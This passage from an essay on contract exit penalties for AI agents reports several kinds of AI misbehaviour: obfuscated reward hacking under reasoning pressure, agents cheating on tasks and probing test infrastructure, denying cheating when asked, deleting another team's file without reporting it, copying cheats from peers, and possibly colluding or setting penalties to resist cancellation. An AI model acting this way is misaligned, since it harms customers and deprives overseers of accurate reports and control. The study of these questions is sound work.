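In this case, θ is 0.4 and the limit is $90. A penalty above the limit leads an agent to back out of the contract secretly instead of openly, so the customer gets neither the penalty payment nor a warning.

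AI training has produced a similar result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The researchers were studying reward hacking, which means passing a check without properly doing the task. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the amount of hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

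A decommitment penalty resembles this training pressure because both penalize a visible sign, such as a phrase in the reasoning or a notice of cancellation, that is easier to remove than the conduct behind it. But Google's training changed the model, while a contract changes only what an agent stands to gain. For a contract to have the same effect, the agent would have to work out for itself how to remove the sign and keep the conduct, or its developer would have to train it on profits after penalties. The customer can also see when the movers arrive. And because paying to leave is legitimate, a contract can keep the fee low enough that leaving openly remains the better choice.

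Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the figures below for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

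| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case that looks much like performance in form only. An agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

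Some of the strongest models have the lowest cheating rates, so a model that is good at finding shortcuts won't necessarily take them. But these rates may be a poor guide to how models handle contracts, where many harmful moves, such as announcing a five o'clock start, break no rule. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, yet in the investment game it was one of the two models whose buyers all offered almost nothing when they could drop the agreed price.

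If a contract lists forbidden tricks, an agent may look for one that isn't listed. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models hacking challenges. Prompts that listed prohibited behaviour and threatened failure cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still cheated under the harshest prompt, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure.

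Asking the agent whether it did the job properly may not help either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Better checking is more promising. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's willingness to game a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader is. A contract can include terms that make a breach easier to prove, such as duties to keep records, share information about performance, allow audits and not hide a breach (Klass 2007, *Contracting for Cooperation in Recovery*). In the house move with a $100 penalty, sending the tired movers earns the firm only $10 more than cancelling openly. If a log of arrival times gave the woman even a one-in-ten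 chance of recovering $120, the firm would do better to cancel.

An agent can also stall, neither performing the contract nor leaving it. If the contract has no deadline, the firm's agent can keep asking for floor plans and box counts until the woman gives up and pays $80 to get out. Each day of this takes up her time but requires almost no effort from the agent. Once she realises that the agent can wait forever, her best option is to pay on the first day. A deadline after which silence counts as leaving would prevent this, but it would also charge people whose agents had stopped running.

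### Lying about other offers

In the two-party model, the seller decides whether to leave partly by estimating how likely the buyer is to leave. Sandholm and Lesser studied honest mistakes in this estimate. A capable agent might cause such mistakes deliberately, and Sajja and Zimmermann note that negotiators with private information have good reason to conceal it.

In the main example, suppose the buyer falsely convinces the seller that the buyer will never leave. The seller stops hoping to collect a penalty and leaves for any offer above 72.5, instead of waiting for one above 87.0. The buyer gains 2.6 on average and the seller loses 0.7. Their combined payoff rises because the seller's waiting was wasteful.

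A capable seller wouldn't believe it, though. Any buyer whose outside offer is below 72.5, including every buyer who is about to leave, wants the seller to leave first and pay the penalty, so all of these buyers would promise to stay. Buyers with worse alternatives want to keep the seller, so they would threaten to leave, hoping it would wait. Sellers who took these statements at face value would be misled, because buyers who promised to stay would leave 31 per cent of the time and those who threatened to leave never would. Sellers who understood this would ignore both statements.

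If agents can make claims without consequence, lies about leaving a contract will work only on naive sellers, though people and weaker agents may well be naive. Evidence such as a signed quote from a rival seller is harder to dismiss, but an agent could have an accomplice write one.

A seller can also use the penalty to test a claim before signing. In the earlier example, the seller signed at a price of 60 with a penalty of 10, wrongly believing that the buyer's outside offers ranged from 50 to 150. If the buyer's agent had claimed this range, the seller could have asked for a penalty of 60 instead. An honest buyer would never have used the exit anyway, so it would lose nothing by agreeing. A dishonest buyer whose offers really ranged from 0 to 100 would refuse, because it would have to pay 60 when it could expect to pay 50 elsewhere. The test is unfair to an honest buyer who worries about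 falling ill, because that buyer would refuse too.

### Agents that act alike

If both parties use copies of the same model, each agent can predict how the other reasons, though not what offers it has received. This could prevent mistakes about how likely the other side is to leave the contract. It could also help the two agents cooperate in ways that harm someone else.

If a guarantor has promised to pay a customer's exit penalties, the customer and a removal firm could collude to collect them. The customer's agent books a removal that nobody needs and cancels it. The firm receives $80 from the guarantor and shares it with the customer. Any two dishonest parties could do this, but they would first have to find and trust each other. If the customer's and the firm's agents were copies of one model, they might collude without sending a suspicious message, though this is conjecture.

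Agents can also do harm without colluding, by doing the same thing at the same time. The $80 penalty in the house move is fair for a single cancellation because it covers the firm's average loss. The firm loses $40 on a Saturday it refills and $200 on one it can't. But suppose ten customers use agents that run on the same model, and the agents all find the same cheaper rival and cancel on one afternoon. If the firm can find only two new customers, it loses $1,680 and collects $800 in penalties.

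Experiments show that behaviour can spread quickly between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents could see their teammates' work. Agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated 94 per cent of the time. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. On a new problem, 70 per cent of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

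The agents imitated one another without conspiring, and they copied ways to pass automated checks, not ways to escape contracts. But if agents share tips about contracts as they shared work in these experiments, a trick such as the five o'clock start could become common before sellers or courts respond. A firm could protect itself by charging more when many customers cancel at once, but then a customer who cancels to care for a sick child would pay extra because strangers' agents had found a bargain.

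### What a person can still afford to cancel

A high penalty protects the other side from a customer's agent, but it also makes the agent's mistakes more expensive for the customer. She can limit this cost mainly by approving each contract before the agent signs, cancelling for free during a short cooling-off period, or capping the total exit penalties the agent may have outstanding.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent makes 100 bookings a year for her, each with an $80 cancellation penalty. Ten are wrong, and she cancels them when she finds out. If she checks every booking, she catches seven of the ten, and each check takes $2 worth of her time. Once, the agent also malfunctions and tries to book 20 vans in an hour, which she is sure to notice.

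| Safeguard | Her cost in an ordinary year | Her cost from the malfunction | Effect on sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800 | $1,600 | They collect every penalty |
| Approval before signing | $440 | $40 | They wait for her answer |
| One-day cooling-off period | $440 | $40 | They get 27 cancellations without a fee |
| $240 cap on outstanding penalties | $800 | $240 | They collect the penalties on what the agent signed |

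Approval and cooling-off save her the same amount here, but they put the risk on different people. If she has to approve the booking first, a good offer may expire while she is in a meeting, but the seller hasn't yet turned anyone away. With a cooling-off period, the agent can secure the offer immediately, and the seller risks turning away other customers for a booking that is then cancelled. An agent could also use the free day to reserve dozens of sellers and keep one, so the rules would need to limit how many bookings each person can have open for the same job. A cooling-off period suits purchases made well ahead, because a free day to cancel a van needed tomorrow would mean no commitment at all.

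Checking everything isn't always worth the trouble. If a check costs c, the chance of a mistake is e, and she catches a share r of mistakes, approval pays only if

c < e · r · k

If each check costs the customer $2, checking is worthwhile for penalties above about $29. She could let the agent sign contracts with smaller penalties by itself. This would also leave her fewer requests to read, which matters because someone who approves 100 bookings a year may stop reading them. Approving a booking may also make her less willing to drop it for a small saving, because people feel more bound by promises they made themselves.

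A cap on an agent's total penalties does nothing about ordinary mistakes, but it limits the damage from a serious failure, even if the person the agent acts for is asleep. It works best if the payment system enforces it, because an agent that has gone wrong may also ignore its own limits. It does little to stop an agent from making many reservations with low penalties, since nine bookings at $1 each count for only $9 toward the cap.

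The stakes are larger for a business. A shop whose agent holds 200 supply contracts with exit penalties of $500 each would have to pay $100,000 to leave them all. The shop could still switch off the agent and have a person or another agent carry out the contracts, but reversing the agent's decisions would be expensive. An owner who has lost confidence in the agent might also keep it running because nobody else understands the contracts. An agent with a strong drive to finish its task could even choose high penalties to discourage cancellation, though this is conjecture.

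### The case for capable agents

Capable agents could also make exit penalties work better. Sandholm and Lesser observe that software is often better than people at finding good contracts in complicated settings. They recommend that the agents choose the penalties when they sign a contract, because the right figures depend on each deal and on what each side believes.

In their example, choosing the best penalties raises the joint payoff to 18.5, from 15.9 with penalties of 30 and 20. An agent can calculate the best penalties instantly, while few people booking a van would try. An agent that correctly estimates how often the other side leaves also avoids harming that side by waiting too long.

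Agents can also bargain over an exit in seconds. Suppose a contract is binding, which gives a joint payoff of 0 in this example, but the buyer can make one final offer to cancel it once each side knows its own outside offer. The buyer doesn't know the seller's outside offer, so it asks for enough money to make a good profit if the seller accepts. The contract therefore ends only when y is above 55 + x/2, although the two would do best to part whenever y is above x. The joint payoff still rises to 15.1, most of the maximum of 20.2 that agents would reach if they managed to share their outside offers honestly. Well-chosen penalties do better than this without any bargaining, because neither side can exploit the other's ignorance as easily.

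People fall short of the theory in ways that agents might avoid. The students in Amsterdam lost part of their possible gain to failed or prolonged bargaining, and some of Wilkinson-Ryan's receivers refused to break a deal however much the pair would have gained. An agent that compared only the sums would have broken the deal, and a suitable penalty would have given the other side a share of the gain.

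But agents that reason more as the theory assumes don't always do better as a group. In An and Lesser's simulated markets, total costs were higher when every agent looked ahead than when none did. In the investment game with a price that the buyer could drop for free, no AI seller made the worthwhile investment, while most human sellers did.
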